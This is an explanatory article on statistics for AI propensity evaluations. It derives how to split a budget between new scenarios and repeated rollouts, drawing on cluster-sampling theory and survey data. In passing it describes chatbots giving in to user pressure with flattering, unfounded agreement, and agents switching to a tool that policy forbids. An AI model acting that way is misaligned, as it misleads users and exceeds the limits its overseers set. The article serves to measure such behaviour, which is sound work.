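# Allocating an evaluation budget between new scenarios and additional rollouts

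## Scenarios, rollouts and the two sources of error

A propensity evaluation tests how often an AI model tends to do something, such as deceive, flatter or refuse, rather than whether it can. The evaluator writes scenarios in which the behaviour might occur, runs the model through them and reports the share of runs in which it did. That share is an estimate, and its error depends on how the evaluator divides the budget between new scenarios and more runs of existing ones. Survey statisticians face the same choice when they decide whether an interviewer should travel to another village or visit another household in the same one. Which option reduces the error more for the same money depends on their prices and on how similar the answers are within a village, or the runs within a scenario.

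### What the evaluator counts

A test of sycophancy, for example, checks whether a chatbot agrees with users or praises them beyond what the facts support. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) explains its scoring with a team lead who suspects, without evidence, that a colleague missed a deadline deliberately, and who asks the chatbot to draft a complaint. Suppose the chatbot first answers that a missed deadline does not establish intent, and the user replies, "I need you to take my side." If the chatbot then calls the delay deliberate, it has failed, because the user added pressure but no new facts.

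The benchmark has 390 sycophancy situations. In each one, a second language model plays the user, following a written plan and adapting it to the chatbot's replies. The conversation lasts for five user messages and five replies. A third model, the judge, scores the whole conversation from 1 to 4, and a score of 2 or higher counts as a failure. With an ordinary system prompt, the eight chatbots in the study failed in 26.2% (Grok 4.6) to 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the situations.

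A *scenario* is one such written test situation, consisting of the prompt, role, tools and environment that the evaluator gives the model. A *rollout* is one independent run of the model through a scenario. The *score* is what the judge or a program assigns at the end of a rollout, here 1 if the behaviour occurred and 0 if it did not. The headline figures above come from n = 390 and m = 1, where n is the number of scenarios and m is the number of rollouts per scenario.

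A scenario can be a conversation or a task for an agent. *PropensityBench* (2025) gives the model a task and two kinds of tools. The permitted tool always returns an error, while the other tool works but the scenario's policies clearly forbid using it. The evaluator records whether the model switches to the forbidden tool. The arithmetic below is the same for conversations and agent tasks.

### Why the same scenario gives different results

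A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the surrounding software usually draws the next token at random from those probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) traces how one different token can lead to a different tool call, which returns a different result, so the agent continues from a different state. Given the same customer message, one run of a support agent may ask a clarifying question, another may check the account first, and a third may recommend passing the case to a human.

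Random drawing of tokens is only one source of variation. The provider's servers process requests in batches, which can shift the probabilities slightly before any token is drawn, and live databases and web pages change between runs. Fixing the random seed prevents neither, as Hydari and Iqbal point out. In a conversational test, the simulated user varies too. Pulipaka and colleagues ran 200 scenarios three times with each of three chatbots. An auditing model classed only 2% of the pairs of transcripts as essentially the same conversation, and attributed 69% of the divergences to the simulated user, 21% to the chatbot and the rest to both. A scenario's rate therefore depends on the combination of model, simulator and judge.

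The verdicts moved as well. On the sycophancy scenarios, two rollouts of the same scenario received different pass/fail verdicts in 29% of pairs.

### Why scenarios differ from one another

The same reruns imply that some scenarios trigger the behaviour nearly always and others hardly ever. Depending on the chatbot, 49–62% of sycophancy scenarios received the same verdict all three times. If every scenario had failed at its chatbot's overall rate on the full benchmark (about 42%, 55% and 64% for the three chatbots), only 26–31% would be expected to get the same verdict three times.

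A capability test shows the same pattern. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on each of 32 test points. Fifteen points passed formal verification every time, one failed every time, and the other 16 passed on some runs and failed on others. If every point had the same pass rate, that rate would have to be about 86% to explain the fifteen, and the chance of five failures in a row on any given point would then be roughly one in 18,000.

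It is hard to design one scenario to be more provocative than another. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote scenarios at three levels of severity, with higher stakes and a more insistent user at the top level, but severity barely changed the fail rate. Domain mattered more, with failures most frequent in conversations about family and friends and least frequent in those about science and technology.

### Splitting the error in two

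Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied the standard statistical treatment of this situation to language-model evaluation. He assumes that the questions in a test are drawn at random from a much larger, unseen population, which Anthropic's plain-language summary of the paper, *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), calls a "question universe". He then writes the score on each question as the sum of the average the model would reach over endless attempts at that question and a random deviation from that average on the test.

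In the model for yes/no scores, the evaluator draws n scenarios from the population. Scenario i has a true rate p_i, the share of rollouts that would show the behaviour in an endless series. Each rollout scores "yes" with probability p_i, independently of the other rollouts. Across the population, the rates p_i have a mean μ, which the evaluator wants to estimate, and a variance σ_b², the *between-scenario variance*.

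Start with a single scenario. One yes/no draw with chance p_i has variance p_i(1−p_i), so the average of m draws has variance p_i(1−p_i)/m. Write σ_w², the *within-scenario variance*, for the mean of p_i(1−p_i) over the population. Chance in the rollouts then contributes σ_w²/m to the error of a typical scenario's average. But that average would miss μ even after a million rollouts, since p_i itself differs from μ, and this contributes σ_b². By the law of total variance the two contributions add up, to σ_b² + σ_w²/m. The final estimate is the mean of n independent scenario averages, which divides everything by n:

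Var(estimate) = σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nm)

The standard error is the square root of this variance. Adding scenarios shrinks both terms, but adding rollouts of the same scenarios shrinks only the second, because the number of rollouts per scenario, m, does not appear in the first.

The reruns of the sycophancy benchmark offer a check on the second term. Two rollouts of a scenario disagree with probability 2p_i(1−p_i), so σ_w² is half the 29% disagreement rate, or about 0.145. With 100 scenarios and one rollout each, the second term predicts a standard deviation of 3.8 points in the overall fail rate across reruns. Pulipaka and colleagues apply the same model to each chatbot separately and predict 3.6–4.1 points. The spread they observed was no larger than predicted.

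Those reruns cannot reveal the first term, because they all used the same 100 scenarios. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which the first term is the only source of error. A model answers 100 true/false questions, giving the same answer to each question every time, and gets half of them right. Repeating the test always produces the same result, but the number of correct answers would vary across new sets of 100 questions from the same source, with a standard deviation of five.

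An evaluator who omits the first term will report error bars that are much too narrow. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) simulate 20 tasks with 20 runs each, with true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. Treating the 400 results as independent observations gives a standard error of 2.5 points. Accounting for their grouping into only 20 tasks raises it to 7.3 points without changing the mean. Miller had also warned against pooling results this way.

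He also warns against lowering the model's temperature (the setting that controls how random the token draw is) until repeated answers agree. If each answer is a single token, true or false, and the rates p_i are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then the between-scenario variance σ_b² is 1/12 and the within-scenario variance σ_w² is 1/6. At temperature zero, every rate above one half becomes 1 and every rate below it becomes 0. This removes the within-scenario variance but triples the between-scenario variance to 1/4, which more rollouts cannot reduce. In his second example, with rates spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the mean moves from 2/3 to 3/4. This shift in the mean is the more serious problem for a propensity evaluation, since a behaviour that the model shows in 30% of runs could vanish from the results.

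*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) calls this split classical and traces it to generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement, and to textbook variance-components models. Miller applied it to language models and gave practical advice but, as Wang notes, no data on how large the two parts are. Later papers build on his split by measuring the parts or extending it to agents, and each uses its own terms.

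| Quantity | Miller | Wang | Milletarì and Kundu |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scenario | question | question | instance |
| σ_b² | variance of the conditional mean | data variance | between-instance variance, τ² |
| σ_w² | mean conditional variance | prediction variance | within-instance variance, q |
| m | K | K | N |

The word "scenario" can mislead here, because Milletarì and Kundu use it for a whole group of tasks that share tools and a setting, such as retail or banking support.

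### How alike two rollouts are

What matters for dividing a budget is the size of σ_b² relative to σ_w². The usual measure is the *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, with the symbol ρ:

ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

The intraclass correlation (ICC), ρ, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups. The groups can be anything with repeated measurements. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) computes the same ratio with agent configurations as the groups, so ICCs from different papers are not necessarily comparable. Here the groups are scenarios, and ρ is also the correlation between two rollouts of the same scenario, because the rollouts share p_i and so have covariance σ_b², and each has variance σ_b² + σ_w².

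For yes/no scores the formula simplifies. The between-scenario variance is the mean of p_i² minus μ², and the within-scenario variance is μ minus the mean of p_i². In the sum the mean of p_i² cancels, which leaves μ − μ², or μ(1−μ). Hence

ρ = Var(p_i) / (μ(1−μ))

Suppose a population has ten scenarios. The model never shows the behaviour in eight of them and shows it half the time in the other two. The overall rate μ is 0.1. The mean of p_i² is 2 × 0.25 / 10 = 0.05, so Var(p_i) = 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. Dividing by 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 gives ρ ≈ 0.44. A randomly chosen rollout has a 10% chance of showing the behaviour, but once one rollout of a scenario has shown it, the next rollout of that scenario has a 50% chance.

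An overall rate of 10% is compatible with any ICC (ρ) from 0 to 1. If all ten scenarios had a true rate of 0.1, ρ would be 0, and a repeat rollout would be as informative as a new scenario. If one scenario triggered the behaviour every time and the other nine never did, ρ would be 1, and a second rollout of any scenario would add no information. An evaluator therefore cannot infer ρ from the overall rate and has to run at least some scenarios more than once to estimate it.

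### Which average, and a budget to spend

The *population target* is the average rate over all the scenarios the evaluator could have drawn, and both terms of the formula count towards its error. The *fixed-set target* is the average rate over only the scenarios in the test set, and only the second term counts towards its error. Wang's example of a fixed set is a driving test with published questions.

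The population target assumes that scenarios are drawn at random, which is only roughly true of real test sets. Pulipaka and colleagues built two candidate scenarios for each place in their benchmark. When a particular chatbot failed on only one of the two, they kept that one. Their scenarios therefore represent a population of somewhat harder conversations than their generator would otherwise produce. More rollouts do not help, because "more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative task mix," as Milletarì and Kundu put it.

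Suppose an evaluator has $10,000 to estimate the population target for some unwanted behaviour. Each new scenario costs $200 to write and check, and each rollout costs $2. The *cost ratio* R, the price of adding a scenario divided by the price of adding a rollout, is 100. A small pilot gives estimates of 20% for the overall rate and 0.3 for the ICC. (These figures are invented for illustration.) The total variance of a single score is then 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, of which 0.048 is between scenarios and 0.112 within them. The scenarios' true rates have a standard deviation of about 22 points around a mean of 20%, so many must be near zero and a few much higher.

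A plan with n scenarios and m rollouts of each costs n × (200 + 2m) dollars. The evaluator could write 49 scenarios and run each once, which spends nearly the whole budget on writing. She could also write 25 and run each 100 times, or write 10 and run each 400 times, for 4,000 rollouts in all. Of these three plans, the first has the smallest σ_b²/n and the last has the smallest σ_w²/(nm). The *optimal rollout count*, m*, is the number of rollouts per scenario that minimizes the sum of the two terms within her budget.

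## Theory: how many rollouts per scenario minimise the error

Under the evaluator's three plans for her $10,000, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points with 49 scenarios run once each, 4.4 with 25 scenarios run 100 times each, and 6.9 with ten scenarios run 400 times each. Comparing these plans doesn't show whether another would have a smaller error, but by 1953 survey statisticians had a formula for finding the best one.

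### From households to rollouts

Cohen, in *Sample Size Considerations for Multilevel Surveys*, credits the formula to Hansen, Hurwitz and Madow's textbook *Sample Survey Methods and Theory* (1953). Cochran's *Sampling Techniques* gives the same solution. A survey organisation pays one cost to add a neighbourhood to the sample, since someone has to travel there and list the households, and a second, lower cost for each household it interviews. Kish's *Survey Sampling* (1965) introduced the design effect, a measure of how much clustering inflates the error, from which planners can calculate the intraclass correlation ρ. Current survey software still includes the rule. The function *clusOpt2*, by Valliant, Dever and Kreuter, takes the two costs, a measure of homogeneity and either a budget or a target precision, and returns the two sample sizes.

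In an evaluation, scenarios correspond to neighbourhoods and rollouts to households. A neighbourhood contains a limited number of households, so the textbooks include correction terms for the share already interviewed, and Cohen presents the simple formula as an approximation. The evaluator's problem is easier because the number of rollouts per scenario is unlimited. The correction terms therefore vanish, and the simple formula is exact under the model of random scenarios and independent rollouts.

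### Deriving the optimum

Let C be the budget that remains after costs that do not depend on the plan, such as checking that the judge scores correctly. Each scenario costs c_s to add and each rollout costs c_r, so n scenarios with m rollouts each cost

C = n(c_s + m c_r)

If the evaluator spends the whole budget, her choice of m determines n:

n = C / (c_s + m c_r)

The variance of her estimate is σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nm). Substituting for n gives an expression in m alone:

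Var = (σ_b² + σ_w²/m)(c_s + m c_r) / C

Multiplying out the brackets and moving C to the left gives

C × Var = σ_b² c_s + σ_w² c_r + m σ_b² c_r + σ_w² c_s / m

The terms σ_b² c_s and σ_w² c_r do not contain m, so no choice of m can reduce them. The term m σ_b² c_r grows with m, because money that goes into rollouts cannot buy scenarios. The term σ_w² c_s/m shrinks with m, because averaging over more rollouts removes chance. To find the balance between them, differentiate with respect to m and set the result to zero:

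σ_b² c_r − σ_w² c_s / m² = 0

The second derivative, 2σ_w² c_s/m³, is positive, so the solution is a minimum. Solving for m, and writing R for c_s/c_r and (1−ρ)/ρ for σ_w²/σ_b², gives

m* = √(R(1−ρ)/ρ)

n* = C / (c_s + m* c_r)

At m* the growing term and the shrinking term are equal, each being σ_b σ_w √(c_s c_r). The four terms then form a perfect square, and the smallest variance the budget can buy is

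Var_min = (σ_b√c_s + σ_w√c_r)² / C

The optimal number of rollouts per scenario, m*, rises as scenarios become more expensive relative to rollouts and falls as rollouts of the same scenario become more alike. It grows with the square root of the cost ratio, so a scenario has to become four times as expensive relative to a rollout before m* doubles.

The optimal number of rollouts per scenario, m*, does not depend on the budget C. An evaluator whose budget doubles should therefore write twice as many scenarios and run each one as often as before. The minimum variance is inversely proportional to C, so halving the standard error takes four times the budget.

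The derivation also gives a simple check for an existing evaluation. The share of spending that goes to rollouts should equal the share of the variance that comes from them. At the optimum, the ratio of rollout spending to scenario spending is m*c_r/c_s, and the ratio of their contributions to the variance is σ_w²/(m*σ_b²). Both equal σ_w√c_r/(σ_b√c_s). If rollouts take 60% of the spending and contribute 5% of the variance, the evaluator is running each scenario too many times.

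Sometimes the required precision comes first and the evaluator wants to know the price. Suppose the variance must not exceed V. Then she needs n = (σ_b² + σ_w²/m)/V scenarios, and the cost is

C = (σ_b² + σ_w²/m)(c_s + m c_r) / V

This is the same product as before with V and C swapped, so the same m* minimises it. The minimum cost is (σ_b√c_s + σ_w√c_r)²/V.

### The $10,000 evaluation

In the running example R is 100 and ρ is 0.3, with σ_b² = 0.048 and σ_w² = 0.112. The optimal rollout count is

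m* = √(100 × 0.7/0.3) = √233.3 ≈ 15.3

and n* = 10,000/(200 + 2 × 15.3) ≈ 43.4. With whole numbers, that is 43 scenarios with 15 rollouts each. The table compares this plan with four others. It splits the standard error into the part from the choice of scenarios, √(σ_b²/n), and the part from chance in the rollouts, √(σ_w²/(nm)). The two parts combine by their squares, like the short sides of a right-angled triangle.

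| Rollouts per scenario, m | Scenarios, n | Rollouts in all | Part from scenarios (points) | Part from rollouts (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 49 | 3.1 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 47 | 235 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| 15 | 43 | 645 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| 40 | 35 | 1,400 | 3.7 | 0.9 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 25 | 2,500 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 4.4 |

The first few additional rollouts per scenario reduce the error most. Moving from one rollout to five means running two fewer scenarios but removes about a third of the standard error. Moving from five to 15 means running four fewer still and lowers the standard error by only 0.3 points. Beyond 15, losing scenarios adds more error than the extra rollouts remove, and at 100 rollouts per scenario nearly all the error comes from having only 25 scenarios.

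With a standard error of 3.6 points and an estimate of 20%, a conventional 95% interval would still be wide, running from about 13% to 27%. To get a standard error of 2 points, she would need 139 scenarios with 15 rollouts each, which would cost about $32,000. With one rollout per scenario, she would need 400 scenarios, which would cost $80,800.

### What a wrong m costs

The evaluator's ρ comes from a small pilot and her prices are estimates, so her m will not be exactly optimal. The loss turns out to be small. Write A for σ_b√c_s and B for σ_w√c_r, so that the minimum variance is (A + B)²/C, and suppose she uses k times the optimal number of rollouts. The growing term in the derivation becomes kAB and the shrinking term AB/k, while A² and B² stay as they were. The variance divided by its minimum is therefore

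(A² + B² + kAB + AB/k) / (A + B)² = 1 + (k + 1/k − 2) × AB/(A + B)²

The fraction AB/(A + B)² is never larger than 1/4, a value it reaches when A and B are equal. So whatever the prices and the correlation, the ratio is at most

(2 + k + 1/k) / 4

With twice or half the optimal number of rollouts, the bound is 1.125, so the variance is at most 12.5% above its minimum and the standard error about 6%. A factor of three raises the variance by at most 33%, and a factor of four by at most 56%, which is 25% in standard error. Because m* is proportional to the square root of the cost ratio R, an evaluator who misjudges R by a factor of four gets m* wrong by only a factor of two. The same holds for errors in the variance ratio (1−ρ)/ρ, which is harder to estimate than R.

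These are worst cases. In the running example, A is 3.10 and B is 0.47, so AB/(A + B)² is 0.115 rather than 0.25, and missing the optimal m by a factor of two raises the variance by 5.7%. Apart from the effect of rounding n, any m from 7 to 38 keeps the standard error within 5% of the minimum. One rollout per scenario is a fifteenth of the optimum and multiplies the variance by about 2.5.

The evaluator can choose any convenient number of rollouts per scenario within the flat range. If good scenarios are slow to write, she can write fewer and run each one more times, up to the top of that range, with little loss of precision.

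### Twenty women per cluster

The Demographic and Health Surveys, a programme of household interviews, had covered about 80 developing countries by 2006. Its interviewers worked in census areas of roughly 100 to 300 households. The census lists were out of date, so the survey team had to visit each selected area and make a new list of households before interviewing anyone. Aliaga and Ren (2006), in *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys*, used the formula to check whether the programme's usual sample of 20 to 30 women per area made sense.

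They took the cost ratios from past budgets and calculated the correlations from published error figures. If the standard error in a past survey was d times that of an unclustered sample of the same size, then ρ = (d² − 1)/(m − 1), where m is the number of women sampled per area. In Cambodia, d was 1.34 with 33 women per area, which gives ρ = 0.025. For the comparison, they used the survey question of whether a married woman was using contraception.

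| Country | Cost ratio, R | ρ | Optimal number of women per area | Number interviewed | Excess standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambodia | 10 | 0.025 | 20 | 33 | 3% |
| Uganda | 10 | 0.037 | 16 | 25 | 2% |
| Jordan | 12 | 0.067 | 13 | 12 | 0% |
| Ethiopia | 12 | 0.052 | 15 | 34 | 9% |
| Haiti | 15 | 0.084 | 13 | 33 | 11% |
| Turkey | 27 | 0.031 | 29 | 20 | 2% |
| Burkina Faso | 48 | 0.058 | 28 | 32 | 0% |
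| Togo | 52 | 0.023 | 47 | 31 | 2% |

Cambodia and Togo had nearly the same correlation, but the cost of reaching another area relative to that of an interview was about five times as high in Togo, and the optimal number of interviews per area was a little more than twice as high. Togo and Burkina Faso had similar cost ratios, but their optimal numbers differed because the correlation was higher in Burkina Faso. Contraceptive use varied more from area to area there, so interviewing many women in one place was less worthwhile.

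The flatness bound can be tight, as it was for the Haiti survey. That survey interviewed about two and a half times the optimal number of women per area. The bound allows an 11% excess in standard error at that ratio, and the actual excess was also 11%. A and B happened to be almost equal there.

Over 48 surveys and several dozen questions, the average correlation was 0.06. With a cost ratio of 20 to 25, this gives an optimum of 18 to 20 women, and Aliaga and Ren recommend about 20. But the correlation varied a lot between questions. It was about 0.01 for whether a woman wanted to delay her next child and 0.22 for whether she had given birth with medical help, presumably because a whole area either has a clinic nearby or does not. At a cost ratio of 20, their tables give an optimum of 44 women for a correlation of 0.01 and 9 for a correlation of 0.20. A survey asks the same women every question,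 so it has to use one number for all of them. Twenty differs from both optima by a factor of about 2.2, which raises the standard error by at most 8%. An evaluator who scores the same rollouts for several behaviours has to make the same compromise.

Costs and correlations can also shift the optimum in opposite directions. Rural areas are more expensive to reach, which favours more interviews in each, but on most questions rural neighbours were more alike than urban ones, which favours fewer. For child immunisation, Aliaga and Ren found a correlation of 0.12 in towns and 0.24 in the countryside. They assumed a cost ratio of 10 in towns and 15 to 20 in the countryside, and the optimum was 9 women per urban area and 7 or 8 per rural area. Likewise, an evaluator with two types of scenario, such as short conversations and long agent tasks, can calculate a separate m* for each.

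The correlations in these surveys are far lower than the 0.3 of the running example. If ρ between rollouts of the same scenario were 0.06, the average between neighbours across the 48 surveys, the evaluator's m* would be about 40 instead of 15.

### Rounding, tiny optima and a limited stock

The formula rarely gives a whole number. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026), in *Realized versus Population Reliability*, derive the same square-root rule for language models and advise comparing the whole numbers on either side of m*. Setting the variance at m equal to the variance at m + 1 shows that m + 1 is better when m*² exceeds m(m + 1). In the running example, m*² is 233 and 15 × 16 is 240, so 15 is slightly better than 16. But n must also be a whole number, and 43 scenarios with 15 rollouts each leave $110 unspent. A sixteenth rollout of every scenario costs $86, so she may as well add it.

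Rounding matters more when m* is small. The lecture notes *Optimum Sample Sizes for Two-Stage Cluster Sampling* work through three invented populations in which a cluster costs ten times as much as an element. The optimum is 1.8 elements per cluster when about three quarters of the variance lies between clusters, and 17 when only about 3% does. If m* is below 1, the notes set it to 1, since a fraction of an element can't be sampled.

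By the shortcut, a second rollout of every scenario is worthwhile only when m*² exceeds 2, which is a stricter condition than m* exceeding 1. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* applies the formula to coding benchmarks, where the within-problem variance was only 0.28 times the between-problem variance, so m* is 0.53 times the square root of the cost ratio. The paper concludes that repetition becomes worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 runs, which is the point at which m* passes 1. But if the choice is between one run of every problem and two, two is better only when a new problem costs more than about seven runs. The study's five runs per problem would be optimal if a new problem cost about 88 times as much as a run.

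A pilot can also produce an estimate of σ_b² that is zero or negative. The formula would then put the entire budget into rollouts of a single scenario. A village survey is limited by the number of households, and the lecture notes recommend interviewing all of them in this case. Rollouts have no such limit, so the evaluator should plan with a small positive ρ instead. Even ρ = 0.01 limits m* to about 100 in the running example.

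The evaluator may be unable to get n* scenarios. Suppose only 30 suitable ones exist, perhaps because she builds them from recorded incidents. She should use all 30 and spend the remaining money on rollouts, which allows 66 of each and gives a standard error of 4.1 points. She may prefer to stop at 15 rollouts of each, which would give 4.3 points and save about $3,000. The lecture notes describe a different case, in which the available clusters are the whole population, so a survey that visits all of them has no between-cluster error. That holds for the evaluator only if she has a fixed-set target.

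The derivation assumes that every scenario costs the same. Hansen, Hurwitz and Madow also treated costs that vary, and Aliaga and Ren reproduce their method. Areas lie closer together as a survey adds more of them, so travel between n areas grows with the square root of n, and each new area costs less to reach than the last. The formula for m* then uses the cost of adding one more cluster at the planned n. Because that cost depends on n, the planner has to solve for n and m together by repeated substitution, and m* now depends on the budget. The same correction works for scenarios. If the first thirty ideas come easily and the next thirty take days, c_s should be the cost of the next scenario, which is higher than the average so far.

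### When only rollouts cost money

Suppose instead that scenarios are free and the budget allows a total of T rollouts. Then n = T/m, and the variance is

Var = (m σ_b² + σ_w²) / T

This increases with m whenever scenarios differ, so the best plan is one rollout of each of T scenarios. Several papers from 2026 prove this independently, for different purposes. Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, need it to compare language models by the probabilities they assign to given responses. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe ask how an evaluator can certify that a model answers consistently across a population of prompts. They say it is a mistake to assume that more rollouts per prompt always help, because repeating prompts makes the estimate worse when the total number of rollouts is fixed.

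The proofs correctly show that one rollout per scenario is the best plan when the budget covers only rollouts. Oyama and colleagues explicitly assume that more independent prompts are available at no cost. In the running example, spreading 645 rollouts over 645 free scenarios would give a standard error of 1.6 points instead of 3.6, but writing those scenarios would cost $129,000. When the evaluator has to pay for writing scenarios, one rollout per scenario is the worst plan in the table.

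*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* makes the same point about coding benchmarks, where each new problem must be written, verified, and new enough that models have not seen it in training. When an evaluator can instead draw scenarios from a large existing pool, such as logged user conversations, one rollout per scenario is close to ideal. She can still compute a valid error bar for the population target, because the spread of single scores across scenarios already includes both kinds of variance. But she cannot estimate ρ for her next evaluation, because that requires repeated rollouts of the same scenario.

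A new scenario may take extra compute even if it costs nothing to obtain. A language model has to process the prompt before it writes anything, a step known as prefill. The server can store the result and reuse it for further rollouts of the same prompt, which then need compute only to generate their text. The square-root rule applies here too, with prefill compute in place of the cost of a scenario. If processing a long document takes four times as much compute as generating the short answer to it, and ρ is 0.3, then m* is about 3.

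### The two-thirds power

Tang, Chen and He (2026) study this prefill case in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* and derive a different formula. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to score well on a reward learned from people's preferences. They want to bound the gap between the model's measured score on a sample of prompts and its true average score. When all prices are equal, they also find that one rollout per prompt is best. When prefill has a separate cost, their optimal rollout count is R^(2/3), whereas the survey formula gives R^(1/2).

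The discrepancy comes from how they combine the two errors. Their result is a guarantee that holds with a chosen high probability. To obtain it they bound the error from the choice of prompts and the error from chance in the rollouts separately, and then add the bounds. The prompt part is proportional to 1/√n and the rollout part to 1/√(nm), so they minimise

1/√n + 1/√(nm)

Substituting n = C/(c_s + m c_r) and squaring gives an expression proportional to (c_s + m c_r)(1 + 1/√m)². Its derivative with respect to m is zero when m^(3/2) = c_s/c_r = R, so m = R^(2/3).

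Adding the two bounds allows for both errors being large and in the same direction. Independent errors often partly cancel, which is why their variances add and their standard deviations do not. In the running example, going from 15 to 40 rollouts per scenario slightly reduces the simple sum of the two parts, from 4.66 to 4.60 points, while the actual standard error rises from 3.6 to 3.8. The simple sum gives too much weight to the smaller part, which comes from rollouts, so it favours running more rollouts per scenario.

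Tang and colleagues also replace both variances with a bound based on the range of possible scores, so ρ does not appear in their rule. This simplification does not cause the 2/3 power, because minimising σ_b/√n + σ_w/√(nm) with the true standard deviations still gives m = (Rσ_w/σ_b)^(2/3), or about 29 in the running example. In what they call a variance-aware refinement, they minimise the sum of the two variances instead and recover the square-root rule exactly.

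The square-root rule minimises the standard error, though the choice of rule often makes little difference. At R = 100, the two-thirds rule gives 21 rollouts, which raises the standard error by less than 1% in the running example. Leaving out ρ can raise it more. If ρ were 0.01, the optimum would be about 100 rollouts per scenario, and running 21 would give a standard error about 30% above the minimum.

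## Theory: what another rollout of the same scenario adds

Each extra rollout of the same scenario reduces the error by less than the one before, because it partly repeats what the earlier ones showed. The *effective number of rollouts* is the number of independent observations equivalent to m rollouts of one scenario. It depends only on m and the intraclass correlation ρ.

### The effective number and its ceiling

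Write σ² for the total variance of a single score, σ_b² + σ_w². By the definition of ρ, σ_b² is ρσ² and σ_w² is (1−ρ)σ², so the average of m rollouts of one scenario has variance

σ_b² + σ_w²/m = σ²(1 + (m−1)ρ) / m

Suppose the evaluator instead runs k different scenarios once each. Those scores are independent, and their average has variance σ²/k. The two variances are equal when

k = m / (1 + (m−1)ρ)

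This k is the effective number of rollouts, and its denominator is the design effect. *Cluster Unit Randomized Trials*, a training chapter from the US National Institutes of Health, uses the same expression for the "effective sample size" of a school or medical practice. As m grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it.

| Rollouts of one scenario, m | Effective number, ρ = 0.05 | Share of ceiling | Effective number, ρ = 0.3 | Share of ceiling |
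|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 5% | 1.0 | 30% |
| 3 | 2.7 | 14% | 1.9 | 56% |
| 10 | 6.9 | 34% | 2.7 | 81% |
| 20 | 10.3 | 51% | 3.0 | 90% |
| 100 | 16.8 | 84% | 3.3 | 98% |
| no limit | 20 | 100% | 3.33 | 100% |

With ρ = 0.3, an evaluator learns about as much about the population from running one scenario 100 times as from running three or four different scenarios once each. Multiplying the effective number by n gives the equivalent number of independent observations for a whole plan. In the running example, 43 scenarios with 15 rollouts each are equivalent to 43 × 2.88, or about 124 independent observations. Dividing the total variance of 0.16 by 124 and taking the square root gives the standard error of 3.6 points found earlier.

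The same arithmetic applies when a language model rates one item repeatedly, with items instead of scenarios as the groups. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected ten ratings per item. For the model with the most correlated ratings, ten were worth 1.116 independent ratings, twenty would be worth 1.123, and no number of ratings would be worth more than 1.130. For the model with the least correlated ratings, the corresponding figures were 1.809, 1.894 and 1.99. The values for twenty ratings are extrapolated from the ten collected.

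An evaluator can reach the ceiling without repeated rollouts if the scored answer is a single token. As Miller recommends, she can read the model's probability for that token instead of sampling it. This gives her the scenario's true rate p_i exactly, as an endless series of rollouts would. The method doesn't work for conversations or agent tasks, where the outcome depends on a long chain of draws.

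### What happens at 1/ICC

In a cluster randomised trial, researchers assign whole groups, such as schools or hospitals, to treatment or control. A common rule of thumb is that returns fall off once a group has more than 1/ρ participants, where ρ is the intraclass correlation (ICC). NIH credits Donner and Klar (2004) with the finding that power increases most between one participant and 1/ρ. The chapter concludes that with ρ = 0.01, typical of school trials, any gain "diminishes rapidly" beyond 100 students per school.

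To see what happens at that point, write v for the variance ratio (1−ρ)/ρ and rearrange the formula:

effective number = (1/ρ) × m / (m + v)

m rollouts reach a share m/(m + v) of the ceiling, which is one half when m = v. The rule of thumb is to use 1/ρ rollouts, which equals v + 1, one more than the number needed to reach half. The share is then 1/(2−ρ), which is 51% for ρ = 0.05 and 59% for ρ = 0.3.

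The value of one more rollout, after m of them, is the difference between two successive effective numbers:

(1−ρ) / ((1 + (m−1)ρ)(1 + mρ))

After m = 1/ρ rollouts of a scenario, one more is worth (1−ρ)/(2(2−ρ)) of an independent observation, which is close to a quarter when ρ is small. With ρ = 0.05, the second rollout is worth 0.90 of an independent observation, the 21st 0.24 and the 101st 0.027.

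So after 1/ICC observations from a cluster, another one still adds information, and nearly half of the possible information remains. In NIH's school example, the first 100 students in a school provide as much information as 50 independent ones, and the second 100 add the equivalent of another 17. Going from 100 to 200 students per school would lower the standard error by 13%, which a researcher might want if the extra students cost little.

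Reaching 90% of the ceiling takes m = 9v rollouts per scenario, or 9(1−ρ)/ρ. That is 171 rollouts for ρ = 0.05 and 21 for ρ = 0.3. The standard error is then about 5% higher than with unlimited rollouts of the same scenarios. Miller says that further resampling has little effect once σ_w²/m is far below σ_b², which means once m is far above v. In his example the true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so ρ is 1/3 and v is 2. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the variance by a third, four by a half and six by five ninths, while the limit is two thirds. The effective number of answers per question is 1.5 with two answers, 2 with four and 2.25 with six. The ceiling is 3, and reaching 90% of it would take 18 answers.

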